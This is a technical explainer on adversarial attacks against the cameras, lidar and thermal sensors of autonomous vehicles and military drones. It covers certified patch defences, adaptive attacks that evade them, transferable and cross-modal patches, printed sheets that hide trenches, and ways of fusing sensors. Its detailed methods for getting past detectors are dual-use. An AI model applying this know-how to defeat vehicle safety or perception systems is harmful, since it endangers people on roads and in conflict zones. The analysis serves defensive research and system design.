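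Larger patches were easier to find but harder to defend against, because masking them removes more of the object. A sheet over a trench is the extreme case, since the mask removes the ground the vehicle needs to assess. The software then has to treat the masked area either as passable, which is what the attacker wants, or as blocked, which would let anyone with a conspicuous print close a road to the vehicle.

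### How PatchCleanser proves its answer

A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one for classifiers, and it works without finding the patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for images with one label.

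PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a blank square and runs the classifier on the result. It does this with 36 overlapping squares, one at a time, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. If all 36 labels are the same, PatchCleanser returns that label.

If the labels disagree, PatchCleanser examines each one that differs from the majority. It keeps the mask that produced the label and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the classifier gives that label all 36 times, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

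The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. The 36 labels in the first round then cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one mask removes the patch and produces the right one. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks removes the patch and restores the right label. A wrong majority label cannot be chosen by default, because the right label would then be in the minority, with a mask that has already removed the patch, and would have passed the second round.

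The guarantee also depends on the size of the patch. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the step s between masks and the mask width m are:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 224, k = 6 and p = 32, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The table applies the formula to the patch sizes that Xiang and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column gives the share of test images for which the proof holds.

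| Patch width | Share of the image | Mask width | Images with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 20.5% |
| 192 pixels | 73% | 197 pixels | At most 0.1% |

For the smallest patch, the defended classifier was right on 83.9 percent of clean images, close to the accuracy of an undefended model. For the largest patch, it was right on only 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing, and the share with a guarantee cannot be higher.

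The guarantee is weaker when the attacker has more freedom. In a test on 500 images, it held for 68.2 percent against a square patch covering 1 percent of the image, but for 49.8 percent when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. These percentages describe test images with known labels. On the road, nobody can check whether a particular image meets the proof's condition, because the check requires the correct label.

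Zheng and colleagues also tested two certified defences for object detectors. Under attack from a single patch, YOLOv3 had an average precision of about 69 percent with these defences, 87 percent with the best uncertified defence, and 32 percent with no defence.

### A sheet larger than the mask

A printed background around an aircraft breaks the proof's conditions. Suppose a drone's camera, 30 m above the ground, sees a square 60 m wide, and a square sheet 40 m wide surrounds a parked aircraft. The sheet fills 44 percent of the image. When the image is scaled to 224 pixels, the sheet is about 149 pixels wide, and the formula gives a mask 161 pixels wide, which hides just over half of the image. Few classifiers would classify the image correctly under every pair of masks that large.

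Flying higher makes the sheet smaller in the image, but the aircraft still stands in the middle of it, so any square mask that covers the whole sheet also covers the aircraft. The proof requires the classifier to recognise the aircraft in the masked image, where it is no longer visible.

The sheet fills more of the image as a ground vehicle approaches it. For a level camera 1 m above the ground with a square image and a 90-degree field of view, a sheet 3 m wide and 3 m long fills about 0.15 percent of the image when its near edge is 10 m ahead, 3 percent at 3 m and 31 percent at 1 m. The sheet is small enough for a patch guarantee at first, but PatchCleanser only guarantees one label for the whole image, so it can't establish whether the ground behind a mask is solid. An attacker can also print a bigger sheet than the designer of the defence assumed.

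### Attacks that take the defence into account

The results of a new defence often look best in its first paper, because the attacks in the test were designed before the defence existed. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its objective. If D(P) is a program's suspicion that the pattern P is a patch, the attacker minimises:

L_attack(P) + λ · D(P)

where λ sets the importance of staying undetected. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting attacks in 2017. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they warned that many defences only appear to work because they obscure the gradient. Such a defence might round off pixel values or add random noise, and the standard attack then gets no useful direction for its next step. The model still makes the same mistakes. The attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or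 average over many random draws, as attackers already do for changing light and distance.

Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in recent patch defences, most of which lost much of their effect against adaptive attacks. LGS, for example, looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can bypass it by making the patch smoother. SAC was also easy to bypass.

PAD held up well, and DIFFender, which uses a random image generator, was less affected than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model and DIFFender's randomness, both of which make it hard to compute a gradient. Attackers have overcome these kinds of obstacles before, so these results may not last.

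Two other programs, Zmask and Jedi, resisted for a better reason. Zmask looks for unusually strong responses inside the network, and Jedi looks for unusually irregular detail in the image. A patch needs these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. But both programs were fairly weak to begin with, raising average precision from 31 percent to only 57 and 59 percent.

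Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than most image-cleaning methods because it generates new attacks against the current model throughout training. But it protects only against the kinds of change included in training.

### The retraining cycle

Developers can quickly train a vision system to recognize a known pattern once they have pictures of it, and they can make more pictures by pasting the photographed pattern onto existing images of trucks. In RAND's radar test, retraining restored almost all of the accuracy lost to reflectors.

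Training on many patterns can also help against new ones. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding programs on their collection, then tested them on two clothing patterns left out of the training images. The table gives the average precision for people wearing each pattern.

| Program | Cloak, before | Cloak, after | T-shirt, before | T-shirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2% | 71.3% | 34.3% | 64.5% |
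| NAPGuard | 52.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% | 70.9% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 37.5% |

SAC improved greatly on the cloak, while Ad-YOLO barely improved, although both were retrained on the same new images. The new patterns were still computed patches made by familiar methods. The results do not show how the retrained programs would respond to an attacker who designs a pattern specifically to beat them.

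An attacker can compute a new pattern with little effort. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on two public detectors and tested it on a third, SSD. On the COCO images, SSD's mean average precision was 32 percent with the patch, compared with 52 to 57 percent with plain white, plain grey or random patches of the same size. The optimisation therefore lowered precision by at least 20 percentage points on a detector that the attacker had not used to compute the patch. Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches outdoors, but published examples without success rates.

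Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that average precision can exaggerate the danger. If a patch makes a detector draw two small boxes around parts of a pedestrian instead of one large box, average precision falls, but a car would still brake. RAND's drone flights produced the same kind of error with the Jeep. Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if no box touches the person. Even by that measure, a patch computed on a single detector succeeded up to 52 percent of the time on other detectors.

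That figure is also biased, because an attack counts as a success if the detector misses even one person in an image. If a patch hides each person 10 percent of the time, and the misses are independent, it succeeds in 52 percent of images with seven people. The rate for a single pedestrian on an empty road could therefore be much lower.

Paint is even easier to change than a computed patch, since a crew needs no graphics card to paint spots instead of stripes. The defender has to notice the change, collect and label images, retrain the model, check that it still works on everything else, and update every vehicle. Suppose this takes R days and the crews change their pattern every C days. If each new pattern works until the update arrives, the share of time during which the paint works is:

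min(R, C)/C

With R = 14 days, crews who repaint every 30 days are protected 47 percent of the time, and those who repaint every 14 days are always protected. Real patterns vary more, and some will fail from the start. Nobody seems to have published how long either step takes in Ukraine.

Hasty retraining can also cause the false alarms on civilian vehicles that Marijan warns about. If almost every striped object in the training images is a military truck, stripes become a very useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose a road carries 50 striped military trucks and 100 civilian vehicles with bold stripes or lettering, and a retrained detector flags 90 percent of the trucks and 30 percent of the civilian vehicles. It produces 45 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so two in five alarms are for civilian vehicles.

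Developers can reduce this risk by adding correctly labeled images of striped vans, buses and awnings to the training data. That takes more time, which gives developers trying to keep up with new paint a reason to skip it. No public test has measured how often military detectors make this error, but PAD's confusion of people with patches shows that a program built to find one kind of suspicious pattern can misjudge ordinary people.

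### Larger and newer models

Newer models are often better at recognising objects, but the evidence that they resist deception better is mixed. In 2025 tests by Zheng and colleagues, average precision under attack without a defence rose from 22 percent for YOLOv2 to 46 percent for YOLOv5 and 65 percent for YOLOv7. DDETR, which uses the transformer design common to most large models, scored below 5 percent. None of these detectors is recent, and the attack methods may suit some designs better than others.

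The attacks described in earlier sections also had mixed results. The larger detectors DINO and GLIP resisted a car pattern computed on YOLOv3 better than older models did. But projected light still fooled Depth Anything V2, and written signs fooled GPT-4o more often than they fooled a smaller model.

No published test appears to measure how well the leading vision-language models of 2026 handle printed ground sheets or patches. Their performance on standard benchmarks is not a substitute for such a test, because those benchmarks do not use images that an attacker has selected to make the model fail.

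Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that many robots and vision-language models process images with the same few encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP. A weakness in one of these encoders can affect every system built on it.

Larger models do make some defences stronger. PatchCleanser's guarantee against a patch covering 2 percent of the image held for 62.1 percent of images when its classifier was a vision transformer, and for 53 percent when it was an older network. The transformer did better because it recognised more images with parts missing.

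### When the picture itself is wrong

All of these methods try to remove errors that a more careful observer would not make. They are suited to defending against optimised patterns, which exploit a model's quirks. But even an ideal observer may be unable to tell a lookalike scene from a real one.

Suppose a vehicle sees grass ahead that could be real ground or a perfect print over a trench. By Bayes' rule:

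P(trench | image) = P(image | trench) · P(trench) / P(image)

If a printed sheet covering a trench looks exactly like real grass, the image is equally likely with or without a trench. P(image | trench) then equals P(image), so the two cancel in Bayes' rule and seeing the image doesn't change the probability of a trench. If one in 1,000 stretches of grass that look like this hides a trench, an observer with only this image can cross them all and fall into one, or avoid all 1,000. Training can't improve on those options because the image contains no information about which stretch hides the trench. If an opponent puts the sheet on the only usable route, the risk there is far higher than the average of one in 1,000.

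Training a model on photographs of printed sheets could help it detect printing flaws. The benefit shrinks as printing improves, and mud on the lens or low camera resolution can hide the flaws that remain.

Some optimised patterns also become lookalikes when the target model is robust. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people would disagree with the original labels on about 10 percent of attacked pictures, because the attack had changed what the pictures seemed to show. They also cite earlier evidence that pictures computed to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people. As a model comes to rely on the same clues as a person, an attacker has to change those clues, and the result looks less like noise and more like a picture of something else.

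A vision model as good as human sight would therefore resist many of the patches described so far, but a vehicle using it could still drive onto a well-printed picture of grass laid over a trench. To detect the trench, the vehicle needs evidence that the camera image does not contain, such as a measurement from another sensor or a probe of the ground.

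## Checking the picture against other sensors, movement, maps and people

A lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse, so a picture printed on a ground sheet hardly affects the measurement. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, make the same point about stickers and paint, which change an object's texture but not its shape. A vehicle can therefore check what its camera sees by measuring something that ink does not change, such as distance or shape.

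| Check | What it measures | What it can expose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Distance to a surface | A road painted on a wall, a flat picture of a hole | The false surface has the shape it appears to have |
| Radar | Distance and speed, in coarse detail | A solid wall behind a painted road | The surface reflects little of the signal back |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | A sheet warmer or colder than the soil | Sheet and soil radiate equally |
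| Second viewpoint | Parallax | Painted depth | The sheet is as flat as the ground it shows |
| Stored map | Change since the last survey | A new sheet, wall or filled hole | The deception is older than the map, or the map is out of date |
| Probe or lead vehicle | How far the ground gives under a load | A sheet over a hole or mud | The danger lies outside the tested strip |
| Person | Whether the scene makes sense | Fresh grass in a shelled field | The print would convince anyone |

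### The sheet over the trench

Lidar can easily tell a flat picture of a hole from a real one. The painted ditch in the parallax example is 20 m ahead and appears half a metre deep. A laser pulse returns from the sheet at 20 m, but from a real ditch it would return from 26.7 m, or from 21 m if the ditch were only 1 m wide. A good lidar is accurate to within a few centimetres, so it can distinguish even the narrow ditch from its picture, which two cameras could barely do.

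Lidar can still miss a narrow ditch if its pulses land on either side of it. If the lidar is 1.5 m above the ground and its beams are 0.4 degrees apart, neighbouring beams hit the ground at about 20 and 22 m, leaving a gap of about 2 m. At a distance of 5 m, the gap is only 13 cm.

If the trench is real and the sheet covers it, the pulse again returns from 20 m, but this time flat ground would give the same result. The sheet may sag by a few centimetres, but ruts and grass can change the height of flat ground by as much. The lidar has measured the distance to the sheet correctly, but that measurement doesn't show what lies underneath.

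The earlier argument from Bayes' rule about camera images applies to any measurement m. Written as odds, it is:

P(trench | m) / P(solid | m) = [ P(m | trench) / P(m | solid) ] · P(trench) / P(solid)

The fraction in square brackets is how much more likely the measurement is over a trench than over solid ground. For lidar and a taut sheet it is about 1, so the measurement barely changes the odds. A check helps only if it measures something the deception doesn't change. Painting a hole on solid ground doesn't change the ground's height, so measuring height can reveal that the hole is fake. Covering a real hole changes the height of the visible surface but doesn't make the ground firmer, so measuring firmness can reveal the hole.

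Parallax fails to reveal the covered trench for the same reason lidar does. Radar may fail too. Radio waves pass through some dry fabrics, but a forward-facing radar's signal hits the ground at a shallow angle, and most of it bounces away from the vehicle.

A thermal camera has a better chance because a thin sheet stores little heat. A tarpaulin weighing half a kilogram per square metre needs about 750 joules per square metre to warm or cool by one degree, while the top 10 cm of soil needs roughly 200,000. If both lose 50 watts per square metre after sunset, the sheet at first cools by a degree in 15 seconds and the soil in about an hour. Air then slows the sheet's cooling. The two temperatures usually cross at some point in the morning and evening, and the contrast then disappears. A cold rectangle also shows only that a sheet is there, because a tarpaulin left on solid ground looks the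 same.

A stored map can expose the trench if the map was made at the right time. The Ukrainian soldiers described earlier scanned their robot's route with lidar before the mission. If the trench is open during such a scan, the vehicle later measures flat ground where the map shows a hole, and the mismatch reveals the cover. If the enemy digs and covers the trench after the scan, both the map and the vehicle's lidar show flat ground. If the sheet is already in place during the scan, the map records it as ground.

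Comparing heights also requires an accurate position. On a slope that rises 20 cm per metre, a position error of 2 m creates a false height difference of 40 cm, more than the 30 cm that Marsal and colleagues' system counts as an obstacle. Jamming satellite navigation makes such errors more likely.

A probe tests whether the ground can bear a load, so it can detect cloth that gives way where firm soil would hold. But it works only within reach, and the vehicle has to stop before it passes the tested ground. If each test covers half a metre and takes two seconds, the vehicle averages 0.25 metres per second, and a 20-kilometre supply route takes about 22 hours. Probing only suspicious places would be faster but would miss a good print, which doesn't look suspicious. A lead vehicle can test the route at normal speed, but it tests only the ground under its wheels, and only for its own weight.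 It may also fall into the trench and be lost.

Software can also lose the benefit of a shape check when a measurement is missing. In the training scores that Hoefs and colleagues computed, a pixel without a usable slope or roughness value keeps its full appearance score. Stereo cameras often fail to measure depth on blank or repeated texture, so a network trained on these scores might rely most on appearance where it has no measured shape to compare it with.

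### When fusion hides a disagreement

Sensor fusion combines several measurements into one estimate, which can conceal a conflict between them. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, distinguishes two main designs. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before the software identifies objects, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. In late fusion, separate programs first find objects and draw boxes around them. The system then matches two boxes, typically if their overlap divided by the total area they cover together exceeds a threshold.

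Suppose a camera model estimates that a painted wall is 60 m away, while radar measures 20 m. A standard way to combine them weights each distance z by the inverse of its expected squared error σ²:

z = ( z_cam/σ_cam² + z_rad/σ_rad² ) / ( 1/σ_cam² + 1/σ_rad² )

Suppose one sensor measures 20 m to an obstacle and another measures 60 m. If the software expects an error of 2 m from each sensor, it averages the two distances to 40 m, which neither sensor measured and which could make the car brake too late. Comparing the distances first would reveal the problem, because they differ by 40 m when the expected difference is about √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 m.

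Neural networks that merge camera and radar data can fail in a similar way. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), attacks on the camera alone severely degraded both depth estimation and object detection, even at moderate strength. The paper attributes this to large changes in the camera's features, which can dominate the merged features. The attacks degraded the image, for example with blur, and did not use printed scenery, but they show that an untouched radar does not automatically correct errors caused by an attack on the camera.

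According to Khan and colleagues, only six of the 48 studies targeted the fusion step itself, while 41 interfered with sensor inputs. Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

### Shaped objects against camera and lidar

The usual argument for sensor fusion is that an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once. Cao and colleagues challenged it with objects that both a camera model and a lidar model would fail to detect. They altered the objects' shape because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. Their program took a digital model of a traffic cone, bench or toy car and moved points on its surface by up to 2 cm in each direction. It simulated the resulting image and lidar scan, then used the gradients of both detection models to adjust the shape.

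The attack was white-box for both models and also required images and lidar scans of the target road. The team tested models from Baidu's Apollo and from Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, in which case no rule for combining the models' outputs would detect it.

In 100 recorded road scenes, the objects succeeded 91 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the object and the pair of models. Random changes of about the same size succeeded 8 percent of the time. Toy cars designed for one pair of models also worked against the other pairs about 75 percent of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

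The physical evidence is narrower. On a real road, a lidar model detected an ordinary 75 cm cube in 84 of 99 scans and the altered cube in one of 108. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so it never tested a full-size object against a camera and lidar together. Instead, it printed normal and altered cones at about one-seventh scale and placed each at 20 positions on a paper road. The camera and lidar models together detected the normal cone at 19 positions and the altered one at two. At full scale, all 20 positions would be only 3 to 3.5 m from the car, in the area where detection of the normal cone had been best.

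Other attacks send false signals to the lidar. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 "frustum attack" that required no access to the internals of the perception algorithms and worked on all eight tested, including ones that combine camera and lidar. A box in a camera image fixes an object's direction but not its distance, so false lidar points at several distances can agree with the same box. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a test that coordinated false camera and lidar evidence, in which the detection model detected the phantom objects in 342 of 400 attempts. The phantoms were inserted into sensor data, which is much easier than deceiving the sensors of a moving car.

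### Patterns that work in visible and infrared light

Ordinary ink controls colour but not necessarily heat, so an attacker who faces both kinds of camera has to find a property that affects both. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, again used shape. They cut patches from aerogel, an insulating material that looks white to an ordinary camera and blocks body heat from a thermal one. Their program searched for an outline that would hide a pedestrian from both, using only the detectors' confidence scores. For each camera it measured progress as:

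d = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − threshold)

The program rated each outline by the smaller of its two d values, so an outline that fooled only one camera scored poorly. The attack succeeded 73 percent of the time on YOLOv3 and 69 percent on Faster R-CNN. A later version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), reports a success rate over 80 percent on several detectors. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes a poster with a colour pattern for the ordinary camera and a cold patch for the thermal one.

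Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, needed only a printed board because dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones. They photographed coloured boards with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict the thermal image from the colours. They could then compute one colour pattern against both. Their formula for surface temperature is:

T_surface = ( αG/(εσ) + T_air⁴ )^(1/4)

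Here α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is how readily the surface radiates heat, and σ is a physical constant. At night G is zero, so by this formula every colour has the same temperature and the thermal pattern disappears. Long and colleagues say the effect persists in sun and cloud, but their claim does not cover darkness, when thermal cameras are most useful.

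In tests on edited images, the pattern's success rates were 57.5 to 74.6 percent. At least some of these figures are averages of the visible and infrared results, so they don't measure how often the attack fooled both cameras at once. For YOLOv5 on the team's own images, the reported 71.5 percent is the average of 69.2 percent in visible light and 73.8 percent in infrared. If both rates refer to the same vehicles, the pattern hid between 43 and 69 percent of them from both cameras. The team also put 1.2 m boards on car roofs and filmed them from drones. It reports that the boards worked from roughly 10 to 100 m, but it presents these tests mostly through example images.

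In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on sunlight by combining materials that emit different amounts of heat at the same temperature. A polished metal with an emissivity of 0.15 emits one-sixth as much heat as a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90. Huang and colleagues argue that this ratio stays the same when the air temperature changes. Their patches succeeded 64 to 86 percent of the time on three image collections, but only 54 to 59 percent in simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes. The reported results come from edited images and simulation, not an outdoor test.

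The ratio is less stable than they suggest because a surface that emits little heat reflects more from its surroundings. Including reflection, the difference between two materials at temperature T is:

(ε₁ − ε₂) · σ · (T⁴ − T_surroundings⁴)

The difference is about 110 watts per square metre for the metal and ceramic at 20°C under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −10°C. It falls to about 21 watts per square metre under cloud that radiates like a surface at 15°C. A pattern that stands out on a clear night may therefore be faint on a cloudy one.

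| Attack | What the attacker had to know | What the attacker had to build | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Both detection models, and scans of the road | A 3D-printed object | Recorded scenes, full-size lidar test, small-scale joint test |
| Wei and colleagues | The detectors' confidence scores | A patch cut from insulation | Edited images and tests with people |
| Long and colleagues | A detector to compute on, and how colours warm up | A printed board | Edited images and drone footage |
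| Huang and colleagues | Detector scores and material properties | A patch of several materials | Edited images and simulation |

A second sensor does make attacks harder, since these took more work than printing one pattern for one camera. All four attacks aimed to hide an object, and none tested how a vehicle judges the ground.

### Weight, power and exposure

Adding a sensor to a small drone shortens its flight. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) cites limits on size, weight and power as a reason why drones under 55 pounds cannot use many conventional defences. The power needed to hover rises roughly with mass to the power of 1.5. For example, a hypothetical 2 kg drone that uses 200 watts and carries a 100 watt-hour battery can hover for 30 minutes. Adding a half-kilogram lidar that draws 20 watts raises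 the total to about 300 watts and cuts the hover time to 20 minutes, mostly because of the lidar's weight.

A sensor's price matters most on machines that their owners expect to lose. Suppose a ground robot worth $20,000 makes 50 trips before something destroys it, and one trip in 1,000 leads to a covered trench. A perfect trench sensor would save an average of 50 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $1,000 per robot, not counting cargo. A sensor that costs more than that isn't worth buying just to detect trenches, though it may pay for itself by preventing ordinary accidents.

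Lidar and radar also reveal the vehicle because they transmit. A radar's signal weakens with the square of the distance on its way to an enemy receiver, but the echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power, so the enemy can often detect the radar from much further away than the radar can detect anything. Thermal and stereo cameras don't have this problem.

### Mostly false alarms

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms if fabricated scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is fabricated, and a checker catches 95 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of real scenes. In a million scenes there are 100 fakes, of which it catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 real scenes. The share of alarms that are genuine is:

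95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 percent

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is therefore genuine. A vehicle that checks one scene per second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour.

A second check on each flagged scene would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would correctly confirm about 90 of the 95 fakes and wrongly confirm about 100 of the false alarms, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two programs that use the same camera can both fail in the same glare, which makes the second check less useful. Knowledge of the place also helps. At a crossing where 1 scene in 100 is fabricated, 49 percent of the original checker's alarms would be correct.

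### Profiting from a vehicle that stops

An opponent who knows that a vehicle stops whenever its sensors disagree can stop it with a harmless sheet. A stationary vehicle is an easier target, and a detour may lead it where the opponent wants it to go. Cao and colleagues point out that a car on a public road can still be hit from behind after a successful emergency stop.

The opponent doesn't need many real trenches. Suppose a detour costs the vehicle's owner $500 in time and risk, and falling into a trench costs $20,000. Avoiding every sheet is worthwhile if more than 1 in 40 covers a trench, so the other sheets can lie on solid ground and still cause a detour each time. If the owner decides to ignore sheets instead, the vehicle is more likely to fall into one of the few real trenches.

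Opponents can exploit other safety responses in the same way. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a drone that loses its control link may hover, return home or make a forced landing, depending on its settings. An opponent who jams the link can therefore trigger a response that the drone's designers intended for accidents.

Vehicles also stop when no one is trying to deceive them. In field trials by Hoefs and colleagues, gaps in the estimate of passable ground left the planner without a route 3.3 times as often with an older system as with their own on a paved course, and 6.9 times as often on rough ground. Their system used both measured depth and a memory of earlier frames, so the trials don't show how much of the improvement came from the memory.

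### Deciding between conflicting sensors

Majority voting works well when sensors make unrelated mistakes. If each of three sensors is wrong 5 percent of the time, at least two are wrong at once in only 0.7 percent of cases. But a deception makes their mistakes related. Over the covered trench, a camera, a lidar and a stereo system would all report level ground and outvote a thermal camera that had detected the sheet.

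A vehicle that follows the sensor with the most cautious reading would avoid the sheet in that case. But if four independent checks each wrongly flag 1 percent of real scenes, at least one will raise a false alarm in 3.9 percent of those scenes. Each added check makes the vehicle stop more often, and an opponent can target whichever sensor is easiest to trigger.

Asking a person adds knowledge that the sensors lack, such as where enemy engineers worked last night. But it requires a working link, which the enemy may be jamming, and time for the person to answer. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 50 metres during a ten-second wait, so it usually has to stop first. An operator responsible for five vehicles with the alarm rate above would receive a false alarm every 20 seconds and might soon approve them without looking closely. The same convincing picture of grass may also mislead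 the operator.

| Rule | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Corrects unrelated errors | One deception can mislead most of the sensors |
| Follow the most cautious | One correct warning is enough | False alarms add up, and opponents can cause them |
| Ask a person | Can use knowledge from outside the image | Jamming, delay, overload, or a print that also fools the person |

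Designers can also specify which sensor to trust for each kind of measurement, such as lidar for shape and the camera for surface type. Cao and colleagues note that Apollo and Autoware already use fixed rules for matching and prioritising sensor results, which are easier to inspect than a neural network. If a road were painted on a wall, a priority rule would make the vehicle rely on the lidar data showing a wall. The rule would not help a vehicle with only cameras and lidar at a covered trench, because the sensors' readings of the surface match and neither sensor measures whether it will hold the vehicle's weight.
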